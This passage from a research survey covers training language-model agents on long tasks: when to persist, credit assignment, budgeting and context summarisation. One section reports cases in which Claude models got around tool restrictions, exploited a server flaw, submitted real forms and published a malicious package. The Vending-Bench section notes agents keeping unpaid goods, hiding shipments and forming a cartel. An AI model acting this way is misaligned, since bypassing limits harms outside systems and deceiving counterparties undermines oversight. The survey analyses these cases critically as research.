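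The fix that worked resembles the rising limit for web agents. The researchers took the 8,000-token version and trained it further on the recordings long enough to extend to 16,000 tokens. Successful attempts rose to 123, compared with 110 for training at 16,000 tokens throughout. Dropping the quarter of those recordings whose later parts the model found least predictable raised the figure to 126. Using only the most predictable half gave 122. It also cut the average run from 17.5 turns to 9.9 on one task that both versions solved every time. A second stage gives the model more passes over the long recordings, so the order of training may not explain the whole gain. Still, in both experiments, an agent that learned short work first made better use of long examples than one that had them from the start.

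### Missing ability or missing habit?

An agent may stop early because it cannot improve its answer or because it does not try. Shen and colleagues' prompt to pause and think again, described earlier, helps distinguish these causes because it did not change the agent's abilities.

A single re-check raised success from 23.8% to 26.1%, and several raised it to 28%. Longer thinking worked less well. Telling the agent to keep reasoning before each action changed the action only 15% of the time, mostly by reordering subtasks, and success levelled off at around 26%. Having the agent propose several actions at each step and take the most common one helped least for the compute used. Another click can show the agent new information, which neither of these methods does.

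Training with the rising limit reached 32.3% on the same 62 tasks, so repeated re-checks recovered about half of the gain from training without changing the model. With so few tasks the fraction is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the deficit came from the agent's tendency to stop too soon. Re-checks on partly trained agents helped most in the early rounds, when this tendency was strongest, and less later, as the agents began to make longer runs that included such checks unprompted.

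The other half is harder to attribute, because it may come from habits that a prompt at the end does not change as well as from new ability. The same doubt applies to the terminal agents, because nobody prompted the 4,000-token version to recheck the faulty data it had called acceptable.

*Are Multi-step Agents Overthinking?* suggests that the habit comes from single-turn training on mathematics and code, which rewards long reasoning followed by one answer. Models may carry that pattern into tasks where they should act and observe the results. As the rising-limit agent improved, it wrote less reasoning per step and took more steps, which fits this explanation. If it is right, agents stop early before multi-turn training because their previous training episodes lasted only one turn. But Gemma's developers did not test this by comparing a model trained on single turns with one trained on many.

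### Frontier models that work around obstacles

These experiments used models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 have caused concern for the opposite reason. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a limit in one of their tools. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish the task as given.

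In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw that let it run commands, and completed its calculations that way. This recovery went far beyond anything the web and terminal agents did, but the model should have reported that the tool had failed instead.

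In one exception, Claude Haiku 4.5 was willing to stop but misjudged where. It had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

Similar persistence appeared in an earlier set of incidents, during cybersecurity tests that an error had left connected to the internet. Forkast reports that Claude Mythos 5 needed an account on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The model tried to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider, opened the account and published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. Of the three models in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, only the most recent recognised that its target was real and stopped without being prompted.

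Such cases show that frontier models can persist, but not how often they do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that cybersecurity tests select for persistence and for creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. The worst outcomes seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found no case as severe as the four already known. Anthropic was looking for harm, so it did not count the runs in which a model gave up on a task it could have finished. These reports also do not state how long the models' training episodes were, so they cannot show whether long episodes produced the persistence.

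### When carrying on is worth it

The check-again result and the incidents are easier to reconcile if we separate persistence from judging when it helps. Suppose an agent's first answers are right with probability a, and a further check corrects a wrong answer with probability f and makes a right one wrong with probability s. Checking every answer then changes the success rate by (1 − a)f − as.

Suppose an undiscerning agent corrects 10% of its wrong answers (f) and spoils 10% of its right ones (s) when it checks them. If 24% of its first answers are right, like those of the untrained web agent, checking every answer raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points. If 80% are right, checking every answer lowers accuracy by 6 points. To break even at 80%, the agent must be four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, while at 24% it roughly breaks even if it is three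 times as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

A weak agent is therefore usually right to carry on, because its work so far is probably wrong, and simply pushing it to persist will help. The better an agent becomes, the more it needs to tell whether its work is already right. The 16,000-token terminal agent ran into this problem when it broke programs that already worked. The web agent probably did too on map tasks, where its success fell after repeated re-checks.

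Even the web agent trained with the rising limit sometimes lacked this judgement. One task required a GitHub project created in 2022. The agent found one from 2021, wrote in its reasoning that the project did not meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. It was allowed up to 30 steps, so a lack of time does not explain why it submitted a project it had recognized as wrong.

Small agents trained under tight limits tend to give up too soon. The public evidence on frontier models suggests that they lack judgement about when to stop, more than persistence, but it doesn't rule out that they also give up too soon on other tasks.

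A longer limit does not give an agent that judgement. If an environment gives credit only for finishing the task, an agent that correctly reports a restriction scores zero, the same as one that crashes. An agent that gets around the restriction scores full marks, and extra steps only give it more time to find a workaround. Developers can score such tasks differently. In Shen and colleagues' large training runs, the grader was a language model instructed to expect some impossible tasks, on which the agent should say that it cannot finish. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions.

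## Can an agent learn the late consequences of early decisions from short episodes?

When a test fails at turn 200 because of a database layout chosen at turn 3, the training algorithm has one problem to solve and the agent has another. The algorithm should make the agent less likely to choose such a layout in future, without discouraging the sound decisions in between. The agent has to work out, at turn 200, that the layout caused the failure. Researchers call both problems "credit assignment", but an agent might learn to avoid bad layouts without learning to diagnose them, or the reverse. Nearly all the experiments are about the algorithm's problem.

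### A cost that arrives after the cut-off

The total reward that follows an action, which determines how training changes the action's probability, is called its return. Most methods compare it with a baseline, the return the agent typically gets. If an episode ends at step T, the return of an action at step t is

G = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t−1)·r(T)

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor.

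Suppose a shortcut at the start of a task earns 1 point immediately but loses 5 points at step 30. Without discounting, its return in a 10-step episode is 1, so training makes the shortcut more likely. In a 40-step episode its return is 1 − 5 = −4, so training makes it less likely. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later loss shrinks to about 0.2 points, so training makes the shortcut more likely however long the episode lasts. The later loss outweighs the early gain only if γ is above about 0.95.

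Even with the 40-step limit, the agent gets only a weak signal to avoid the shortcut if it can take it at any step and the penalty always comes 30 steps later. The penalty then arrives before the episode ends only if the agent takes the shortcut in the first 10 steps. If the agent takes one shortcut at a random step, its average return is −0.25, instead of the −4 it would get if the penalty always arrived in time.

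Language-model agents usually get a single score at the end of an episode, so what they learn about early decisions from a short episode depends on why it is short. If the whole task is to add one feature to a program, a hasty design can pass the tests and get full marks, because its problems appear only when someone extends the program later. Training then rewards the bad decision. If a longer task is cut off early, the unfinished run usually scores zero whether the design was hasty or careful, so the score often gives no information about which was better.

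### Carrying the later cost back

The hopping robot could learn from 200-step episodes because the scoring at the cut-off included an estimate of the reward still to come. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. The return becomes the reward up to step T plus γ^(T−t)·V, where V is that estimate at step T. In the shortcut example, if V at step 10 is −5, the return is 1 − 5 = −4, the same as in a 40-step episode.

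The estimate itself can come from 10-step episodes if some of them start later in the task:

1. An episode from step 20 to step 30 runs into the cost, so the algorithm learns that the situation at step 20 is worth −5.
2. An episode from step 10 to step 20 ends in that situation, which carries the −5 back to step 10.
3. An episode from the start to step 10 carries it back to the shortcut.

This works only if some training covers steps 20 to 30 after a shortcut. The situation must also show that the agent took the shortcut, or the estimate will average runs with and without it. Short pieces of long tasks can meet the first condition, but a collection of tasks that all finish within 10 steps can't, however many tasks it contains.

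Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move cost a point, and episodes started on random squares and lasted three steps. The ordinary agent learned to head for the nearer goal. With bootstrapping, the agent learned to head for the richer goal from every square, even those too far away to reach it in one episode. The researchers warn that the method needs reliable predictions, and recommend varied starting points so the agent sees enough of the task. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later tested the technique on other simulated bodies and found significant improvements, especially for two that often kept moving until time ran out.

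*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, applies a similar idea to a 32-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote mathematics answers of up to 24,000 tokens, but the developers updated it after every 8,000, using a value estimate in place of the unwritten part. It reached 62% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and took 60% less time to train than with the standard method. With the settings used, the update for each token depended directly on only about the next 20 tokens, so nearly all the information about whether an answer would turn out right came from the value estimates.

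The model resumed its unfinished answers in the next round, so the developers saved time by not waiting for them to finish. They trained the value estimates only on finished answers. Because the training covered the later states, this result does not show that 8,000-token episodes are enough.

Other language-model training handles the cut-off more crudely. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training in which an 8,000-token limit initially cut off about 40% of the model's answers. Leaving these out of the update made answers shorten more slowly, but it only removes a penalty for being unfinished and adds no information about how the answers would have ended.

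Another approach gives credit for finished parts. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put three mathematics problems into one 8,000-token answer and counted each correct solution completed before the cut-off. This used about 80% fewer tokens per training step than single problems with a 32,000-token limit, and accuracy on single problems still rose slightly above the starting model's. The method preserves a training signal, but it cannot teach late consequences because the three problems were independent, so a mistake in the first had no effect on the third.

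The evidence is thinner for agents. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to save computation in RL, concludes that researchers have not established that training on unfinished attempts works for agent tasks whose reward is decided late.

### Why a long episode teaches slowly

The return from a longer episode includes the late consequences of an early decision, but it also includes the effects of everything else that happened. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering setup in which runs averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, GRPO penalises the dozens of correct actions after it just as much.

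Over many runs, these errors tend to cancel, because a harmless action turns up about equally often in successes and failures, while a harmful one turns up more often in failures. But if an early choice raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 200 runs with each option. At 131,000 tokens per run, that is 52 million tokens in total. Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 100 times as many runs.

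Zhang notes that most actions in a long run are routine and that a few decisive ones may account for much of the difference in outcomes. Some choices look bad only in hindsight, because the agent had no way to get the information it needed. Most current methods do not distinguish these choices from errors of judgement.

The survey also describes a set of experiments, called RAGEN, in which agents responded to such a weak signal, a final score alone, by settling into repetitive, safe behaviour. This fits the behaviour of the web agents described earlier, which wandered when they trained with a fixed limit of 30 steps but improved when the limit rose gradually.

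### Scoring individual steps

Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 are meant to identify which steps mattered. The simplest approach would be to return to each situation, try different actions and run every branch to the end, but this takes a great deal of computation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that needs less, called GiGPO. Attempts at the same task often pass through identical situations, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO groups these situations and compares what followed each action.

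In their example from a simulated online shop, the agent clicks the second item on a results page, finds that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. In another attempt, it moves to the next page and fails. Plain GRPO would reward both clicks in the successful attempt equally. GiGPO discounts later rewards, so it ranks clicking the first item, which led to the purchase sooner, above clicking the second, and ranks both above moving to the next page. It adds this comparison to the score for the whole attempt. Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld, the household simulator, and more than 9% on WebShop, the simulated shop, with almost no extra computing time.

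These comparisons can still mislead, because later actions also affect the result. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts that both correctly selected a three-meat flavour of snack. One completed the purchase in 8 steps, while the other browsed further and took 23. GiGPO gave the same correct click a credit of +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. In a household task, the agent had to cool a pot but washed it instead. GiGPO gave the useless washing +4.13 in an attempt that later succeeded for other reasons.

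AdaStep reduces the weight of such comparisons when they are noisy. For each recurring situation, the weight is the fraction of the variation in returns that comes from differences between actions:

w = variance between actions / (variance between actions + average variance after the same action)

If the same action leads to very different results, w is close to 0 and the agent learns mainly from the score for the whole attempt. If the choice of action explains most of the variation in results, w is close to 1. AdaStep changed the credits for the two flavour clicks to 1.07 and 0.35. The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with each method.

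| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 70.4% | 43.0% |
| GiGPO | 88.0% | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| AdaStep | 93.0% | 80.3% | 48.7% |

The benefit is less consistent than this table suggests. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO did no better than GRPO on ALFWorld, though it raised success on WebShop from 39% to 65%. The tasks are also fairly short, typically 5 to 20 turns according to Zhang. GiGPO also depends on situations that recur exactly. Web pages and rooms in a simulator do recur, but a software project rarely returns to the same state after 100 different edits.

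*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the same two kinds of credit differently. It sets the mix for each step according to the probability the model assigned to its own response, on the theory that steps with less probable responses are more likely to be real decisions. Its method had the highest mean success of those compared on ALFWorld and WebShop.

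Zhang's survey covers methods that do not need recurring situations:

- Turn-PPO treats each complete turn as one action and estimates its value. It was more stable than standard PPO, an RL method with a learned value estimate, and performed better on WebShop and Sokoban.
- AgentPRM trains a model to score steps by comparing value estimates at successive steps. Its developers report that this needed about an eighth as much data as running many continuations from each step.
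- SWEET-RL gives the scoring model information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer and the rest of the run.

All three depend on learned judgements of how well a run is going, as bootstrapping at a cut-off does. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that these judgements can be unreliable. The 4-billion-parameter model scored only 38.5% on ALFWorld with standard PPO, half its score with GRPO. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, PPO was also worse than GRPO on ALFWorld but much better on WebShop. Training with a value estimate can penalise an early decision for harm it causes later, but a poor estimate can also lead to penalties for decisions that cause no harm.

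### When the agent must find the cause itself

Step-level scoring improves what the agent learns to do, but it does not require the agent to explain a failure. Methods in which a language model judges a finished run come closer to that skill. The method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) judges each step using information available only after the episode ends. According to Zhang, a language model considers how each turn might have gone differently, without running the alternatives.

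Zhang warns that the outcome alone is not enough to tell whether a step caused it or the agent was lucky. Even a complete text record can be consistent with an action having helped or having harmed, if something the record leaves out, such as the state of a server, influenced both the action and the result. The reliable test is to restore the situation before the action, try an alternative, and continue both branches under the same conditions. Models may also overrate their own steps, a risk Zhang notes for CAPO, a method in which a model criticises its own reasoning.

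A debugging agent faces a harder version of the same problem, because it may not know that anything has failed until it runs the right test. None of these studies compares how well agents trained on short and long episodes trace failures to their causes. An agent trained only on short tasks would seldom practise finding a cause 200 turns back, but it might already know from pretraining that database layouts often cause such failures. It could also practise on the saved record of a long failed run, in an episode where its only task is to find the cause.

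### Chaining short problems into long ones

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) studied how a training algorithm can teach long sequences of dependent steps when only the final answer is scored. They built the sequences from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In their example, the first problem asks what a babysitter earns for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, which is $10. The second sets the price of a wallet at ten times that answer and asks how much more money a girl needs to buy it, which is $5. The third uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter that someone writes to two friends twice a week, and asks how many pages that makes in a year. The model gets credit only for the last answer, 1,040, and a mistake in the first problem would make that answer wrong.

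They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by RL on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five. Each stage lasted 200 updates, and the answer limit rose from 768 tokens for one problem to 1,536 for four or five. The table compares this curriculum with other ways of using the same amount of computation. The columns show accuracy by the number of problems in the chain.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
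|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Rising from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Practice on single problems hardly helped with chains, and practice on only the longest chains did not help with them. Practice on progressively longer chains nearly tripled success on chains of four and five problems. It also raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 5.1% to 10.5%, a gain of fewer than two of the 30 problems.

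The curriculum also worked with fewer long examples than short ones. In a separate comparison with chains of up to four problems, a training set with 175 single problems and only 50 chains of four did about as well as one with 100 examples of each length, but took 24% more training tokens. A developer with few long examples can therefore compensate with many short ones and more training.

Motwani and colleagues explain the results with a simple probability model. The chance of getting problem j right, if all earlier ones are right, is p·σⱼ, where p is the AI model's reliability on a single problem and σⱼ is its reliability at the extra work required at depth j, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The chance of completing a chain is the product of these terms. If σⱼ were always 1, 82.8% accuracy on single problems would give 68.5% on pairs, but the untrained model solved only 35.1%.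 Part of that gap may arise because inserting an earlier answer into a problem can produce more awkward numbers than the original had.

The paper then proves how many attempts a useful update needs. When a chain is scored only at the end, the training signal's strength relative to its noise is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance of completing the chain. If each problem has a 50% chance of success, a chain of 20 succeeds about once in a million attempts. So if training starts with full-length chains, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with their length.

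With the rising curriculum, the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the chain's length. By the time the model trains on chains of 20 problems, it solves the first 19 reliably, so most attempts reach the new one. For half of all 20-problem chains to succeed, each problem needs a reliability of about 96.6%. Near the end of a stage, only about one attempt in 29 fails at the new problem, so training needs enough attempts to include such failures. Under the same assumptions, scoring the model after every problem would work as well as the curriculum.

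The theorem does not fully explain the experiment. It predicts that a random mix of lengths up to five should take about five times as long as the curriculum, but the model trained on the mix did much worse than the untrained model. Chains of five are also too short for the exponential problem to be severe. The untrained model solved 3.6% of them, and each update compared attempts in groups of 16. If all chains were equally hard, 44% of these groups would have contained at least one success.

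Motwani and colleagues also tested whether the model had gained a new ability or just become more consistent. They gave it up to 128 attempts at chains of six, seven and eight problems, all longer than any in training. With more attempts, the model trained by RL on single problems soon did no better than the original. The model trained on the curriculum stayed well ahead of the original even at 128 attempts. The researchers conclude that it had learned new skills.

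However, greater consistency could produce the same gap. If the original model solved a chain once in 1,000 attempts, it would have a 12% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. If training raised its success rate to 2%, that chance would be 92%. On long chains, a modest improvement on each problem can raise the success rate this much, so the test does not rule out that training mainly helped the model combine abilities it already had.

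The proof also assumes that training below a given depth cannot improve the skill specific to that depth. In the mathematical model, each σⱼ has its own parameters, which shorter chains never change. Training on chains of two problems can make the agent more likely to reach the third problem, but not better at solving it. The theorem is therefore not evidence that short episodes fail to teach long-range skills, because the proof assumes they do.

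The measured accuracies support the premise only in part. Dividing the success rate on chains of three by the success rate on chains of two gives a rough estimate of how often the model solves a third problem after getting two right. The estimate was 57% before training, 51% after training on chains of up to two, and 67% after training on chains of up to three, as the premise predicts. For the fourth problem, the same calculation gives 33% before training, 42% after chains of up to two, and 45% after chains of up to four. Most of that improvement came before the model had trained on chains longer than two. The estimates are crude because chains of different lengths contain different problems, but they suggest that skills at different depths are not as separate as the proof requires.

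## Where does an agent learn to budget time, money and memory?

When an agent overspends early in a job, the consequences come later. If it uses 80 of its 100 steps on the first half, it may see nothing wrong until it runs out.

Limits on steps and tokens restrict the agent's own work. A money budget covers both tokens and tools, such as a search engine that charges per query. Time is harder to track because a model observes tokens, not elapsed time, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out. When an agent only writes text, more time means more tokens, but *Timely Machine* (2026) notes that this no longer holds once the agent has to wait for tools. The context window is a budget too, since every log file the agent reads leaves less room for the rest of the task.

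An agent practices budgeting only when the way it divides a resource affects its score. If a task takes 20 steps and the limit is 200, careful and wasteful attempts both earn full marks, and if the task can't be finished within the limit, both earn zero.

### A case with 100 steps

Suppose an agent has 100 steps and two possible approaches. One takes all 100 steps and succeeds half the time. The other takes 30 steps and succeeds 35% of the time. Three tries at the shorter approach succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.65³, or 72.5%, and leave 10 steps for checking. Each short try would need only a 21% chance of success for the three together to match the single long attempt.

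This assumes the tries are independent. If all three misread the task in the same way, they all fail, and the second and third add nothing. Three tries are still the better plan unless they succeed or fail together on more than 60% of tasks.

With a 30-step training limit, the agent could learn the quick approach, but it would never practise dropping a failed try and starting another. A limit of 1,000 steps would not teach the choice well either. At least one of ten long attempts in a row would succeed 99.9% of the time, so the better plan would score barely higher. To learn this kind of budgeting, an agent needs a limit that allows several tries but still forces it to choose among them.

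### Telling an agent what it has left

The simplest remedy is to show the agent its remaining budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on web research. It allowed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 searches and 100 page visits per question on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts. The model made about 14 searches and one page visit per question, and answered 12.6% correctly. It often stopped because it had settled on an answer or found no way forward.

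The researchers then added a short guide to spending at different budget levels, and a note after each tool result showing the calls used and remaining. Accuracy rose to 14.6%. Across three models and three benchmarks, it rose in all nine comparisons by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, though several of these gains are within the variation between runs. The note also saved money. With only 10 calls per tool, the informed agent scored 12.8% at 6.8 cents per question, while the uninformed agent with 100 calls per tool spent 9.9 cents for about the same accuracy.

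Small models do poorly even when told their budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told two Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget at every turn. The models worked in AppWorld, where an agent writes Python to operate simulated apps. With a budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model finished only 37% of tasks in time and the 4-billion-parameter one 19%, though some of those failures must come from inability to do the task rather than poor budgeting.

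RL that rewarded only task success improved on this. But the resulting agents often went over budget and used similar amounts whatever the budget was, although they saw the same budget messages. Showing agents the budget is therefore not enough to make them stay within it or adjust to it, at least for models of this size.

### Making overspending count

Lamb and colleagues then drew a budget at random for each training episode and compared several ways of penalising an agent that exceeded it. Under one, the software ended the attempt as soon as the budget ran out. Under another, the agent could continue, but an attempt that went over budget scored zero even if it succeeded.

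Letting the agent continue past its budget worked better than the hard stop. Averaged over all budgets and settings, this method's success rate within budget was 3.3 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 7.6 points for the hard stop. The extra steps could never earn a reward, but they gave the agent actions to learn from that a hard stop would have cut off. When another attempt at the same task succeeded within budget, the update made the actions that went over budget less likely.

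The penalty can also be too harsh. Agents trained with a score of −1 for any overspending generally kept to their budgets best, but their success was 6.0 points below that of the best method, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

The trained agents changed how they worked as well as when they stopped. The 9-billion-parameter agents made about 1.9 app requests per step when they had 10 steps available, and about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one per step with either budget. The better methods also still worked at budgets not used in training and on a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

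Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained search agents with allowances of one to five searches. At first the agent saw its remaining allowance at every turn, and later only the total at the start. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.1% of questions correctly, compared with 22.7% for the same model with a budget display and no training. An agent trained by RL without varying budgets reached 40.3%, so most of the improvement came from learning to search, and budget training added about three points. On one benchmark, the agent still improved from about 40% to 42% when its allowance rose from five searches to eight, more than it had in training.

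So agents can learn to budget in fairly short episodes. The evidence on whether longer episodes teach it better is more limited than for recovery or persistence. The comparison between the hard stop and the zero score comes closest to a direct test, but Lamb and colleagues trained each version only once per setting.

### Rewarding speed

A developer can also make an agent economical by discounting later rewards. In *GEM*, a collection of training environments, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model guess a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was higher or lower.

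Without a discount (γ = 1), finding the number on the 25th guess is worth as much as finding it on the sixth. At γ = 0.9, discounted to the first guess, success on the sixth is worth 0.59 and success on the 25th only 0.08. In the experiment, lower values of γ led to fewer guesses, and the agent approached 5.6 per game, the reported optimum for binary search (always guessing the middle of the remaining range). The usual multi-turn form of GRPO fixes γ at 1, so developers who use it adjust the turn limit instead.

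Discounting teaches the agent to hurry, which is only part of budgeting, because the agent has the same reason to be quick whether it has 10 turns or 1,000. Discounting can also make a harmful shortcut look worthwhile, as γ = 0.9 did in the earlier example with a delayed penalty.

### Dividing tokens among linked problems

*R-HORIZON* (2025) examines budgeting within a single answer by linking mathematics problems into dependent chains, like the school problems described earlier. The reasoning models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, spent more tokens on the early problems than on the later ones, and did not give harder problems a sensible share of the tokens.

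The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with RL on either single problems or chains of problems, rewarding only the last answer. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and the easier MATH500.

| Further training | AIME, single problems | AIME, chains of two | MATH500, chains of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 16.4% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 57.9% | 16.7% | 8.4% |
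| Chains of two | 65.4% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 62.9% | 34.8% | 50.6% |

Training on chains also led the model to write shorter answers and divide its tokens more sensibly. In one example with four linked problems, the model trained on single problems spent 3,154 tokens on the first and 10,901 on the second, because it overlooked a number given in the second problem and concluded that it couldn't be solved without more information. It then guessed the third answer and never attempted the fourth. The model trained on chains solved all four in 9,336 tokens.

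A likely cause of this drop in token use is that the model reasons unreliably over long stretches. Its errors on long chains clustered around 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into the answer, so a model that wastes fewer tokens gets further before it goes wrong. Token limits did not force the drop, since the researchers set the training limit at 40,000 tokens to avoid cutting answers off. The chains also gave the model practice at carrying results forward, so better token allocation may explain only part of the higher accuracy.

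In a separate run, the team trained on single problems and raised the token limit from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 32,000. Accuracy on AIME rose by 36.6 percentage points for single problems but only 9.1 for chains of two. The last increase made answers much longer without much benefit for either. The model learned to divide its effort mainly by training on tasks with several parts, and the higher limit helped little.

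### Keeping to a clock

The strongest models differ widely in how well they manage time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%.

When the researchers asked the agents to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, although it adjusted more on open-ended work such as optimising a program. Swapping the scaffolds of Astra and Fable preserved most of the difference between them, so it comes mainly from the models.

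Having a clock was therefore not enough for Fable, but time information did help. When the researchers removed time cues from the record of a run and asked the models how long it had taken, the typical error grew by a factor of 5 for Sol, 2.5 for Astra and 1.9 for Fable.

An agent that uses its full time has also not necessarily divided it sensibly. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, 14 included a command to sleep after the agent appeared to have finished. Sleeping may be harmless on a finished task, and better than continuing to work, which broke working programs in the terminal experiments.

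### Running a business for a simulated year

Money is also hard to budget because an agent has to spend it now to earn more later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job was simple, but the agents of that time often got worse as the run went on.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and scores the agent on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a run takes many millions of tokens, and the agent must cope with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports early 2026 results in which Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. GPT-5.1 did worse, partly because it trusted suppliers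 too much. It bought soda at $2.40 a can and paid a supplier that had already gone out of business.

By September 2026 the best balances had nearly doubled. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 averaged $1,947 less than its predecessor, Opus 5, but that difference is within the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5.

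These agents can keep a business solvent for a simulated year. The balance is only a rough measure of budgeting, though, because hard bargaining and dishonesty also raise it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, points out that final results alone show little about why an agent succeeded. They show even less about how long its training episodes were.

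### Learning to summarise

A run of millions of tokens far exceeds most models' context windows. The usual solution is context compaction, in which the model summarises the history when the window is nearly full and the scaffold replaces the old text with the summary. The agent loses anything the summary leaves out, unless it can look that information up again.

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) made summarizing earlier work part of RL for coding agents. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remained, the agent summarized its goal, progress, unresolved errors and likely next steps, then continued with only that summary and its last two turns. It could do this up to three times per attempt. Each summary received the score for the finished task instead of being scored separately.

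The table compares agents with 30 and 106 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. All of them could summarise during the tests.

| Training | SWE-bench, 30B | Terminal-Bench, 30B | SWE-bench, 106B | Terminal-Bench, 106B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| RL without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| RL with compaction, but no updates for writing summaries | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
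| RL with compaction, including updates for writing summaries | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Agents that trained with summaries and learned to write them did best in every column. For the smaller model, RL without compaction was worse than no RL. *ReSum* (2025) offers a possible reason, that agents at first reason poorly from summaries because their training did not include any. Learning to write the summaries added 1.5 to 7.8 percentage points on top of the benefit of working from them. The summaries also grew longer and more detailed when agents learned to write them, while those of the 106-billion-parameter agent shrank without this training.

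Li, Hou and colleagues also trained the larger model without compaction, in a single window of 160,000 tokens. It scored 64.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 66.4% for the agent trained and tested with compaction. But the agent with compaction could fill its 80,000-token window four times, so it had up to twice as much room in total. Its score fell to 61.8% when it had to work in a single 160,000-token window without summaries, so part of what it had learned was specific to working with summaries.

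These results suggest that practice in long episodes works better than adding a summariser only at use, but a good enough summariser can make up much of the difference. When a stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote the summaries for the untrained 30-billion-parameter agent, the agent scored 55.5% on SWE-bench, almost the same as after full training. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) goes further and trains a separate model to manage the agent's context, while leaving the agent unchanged.

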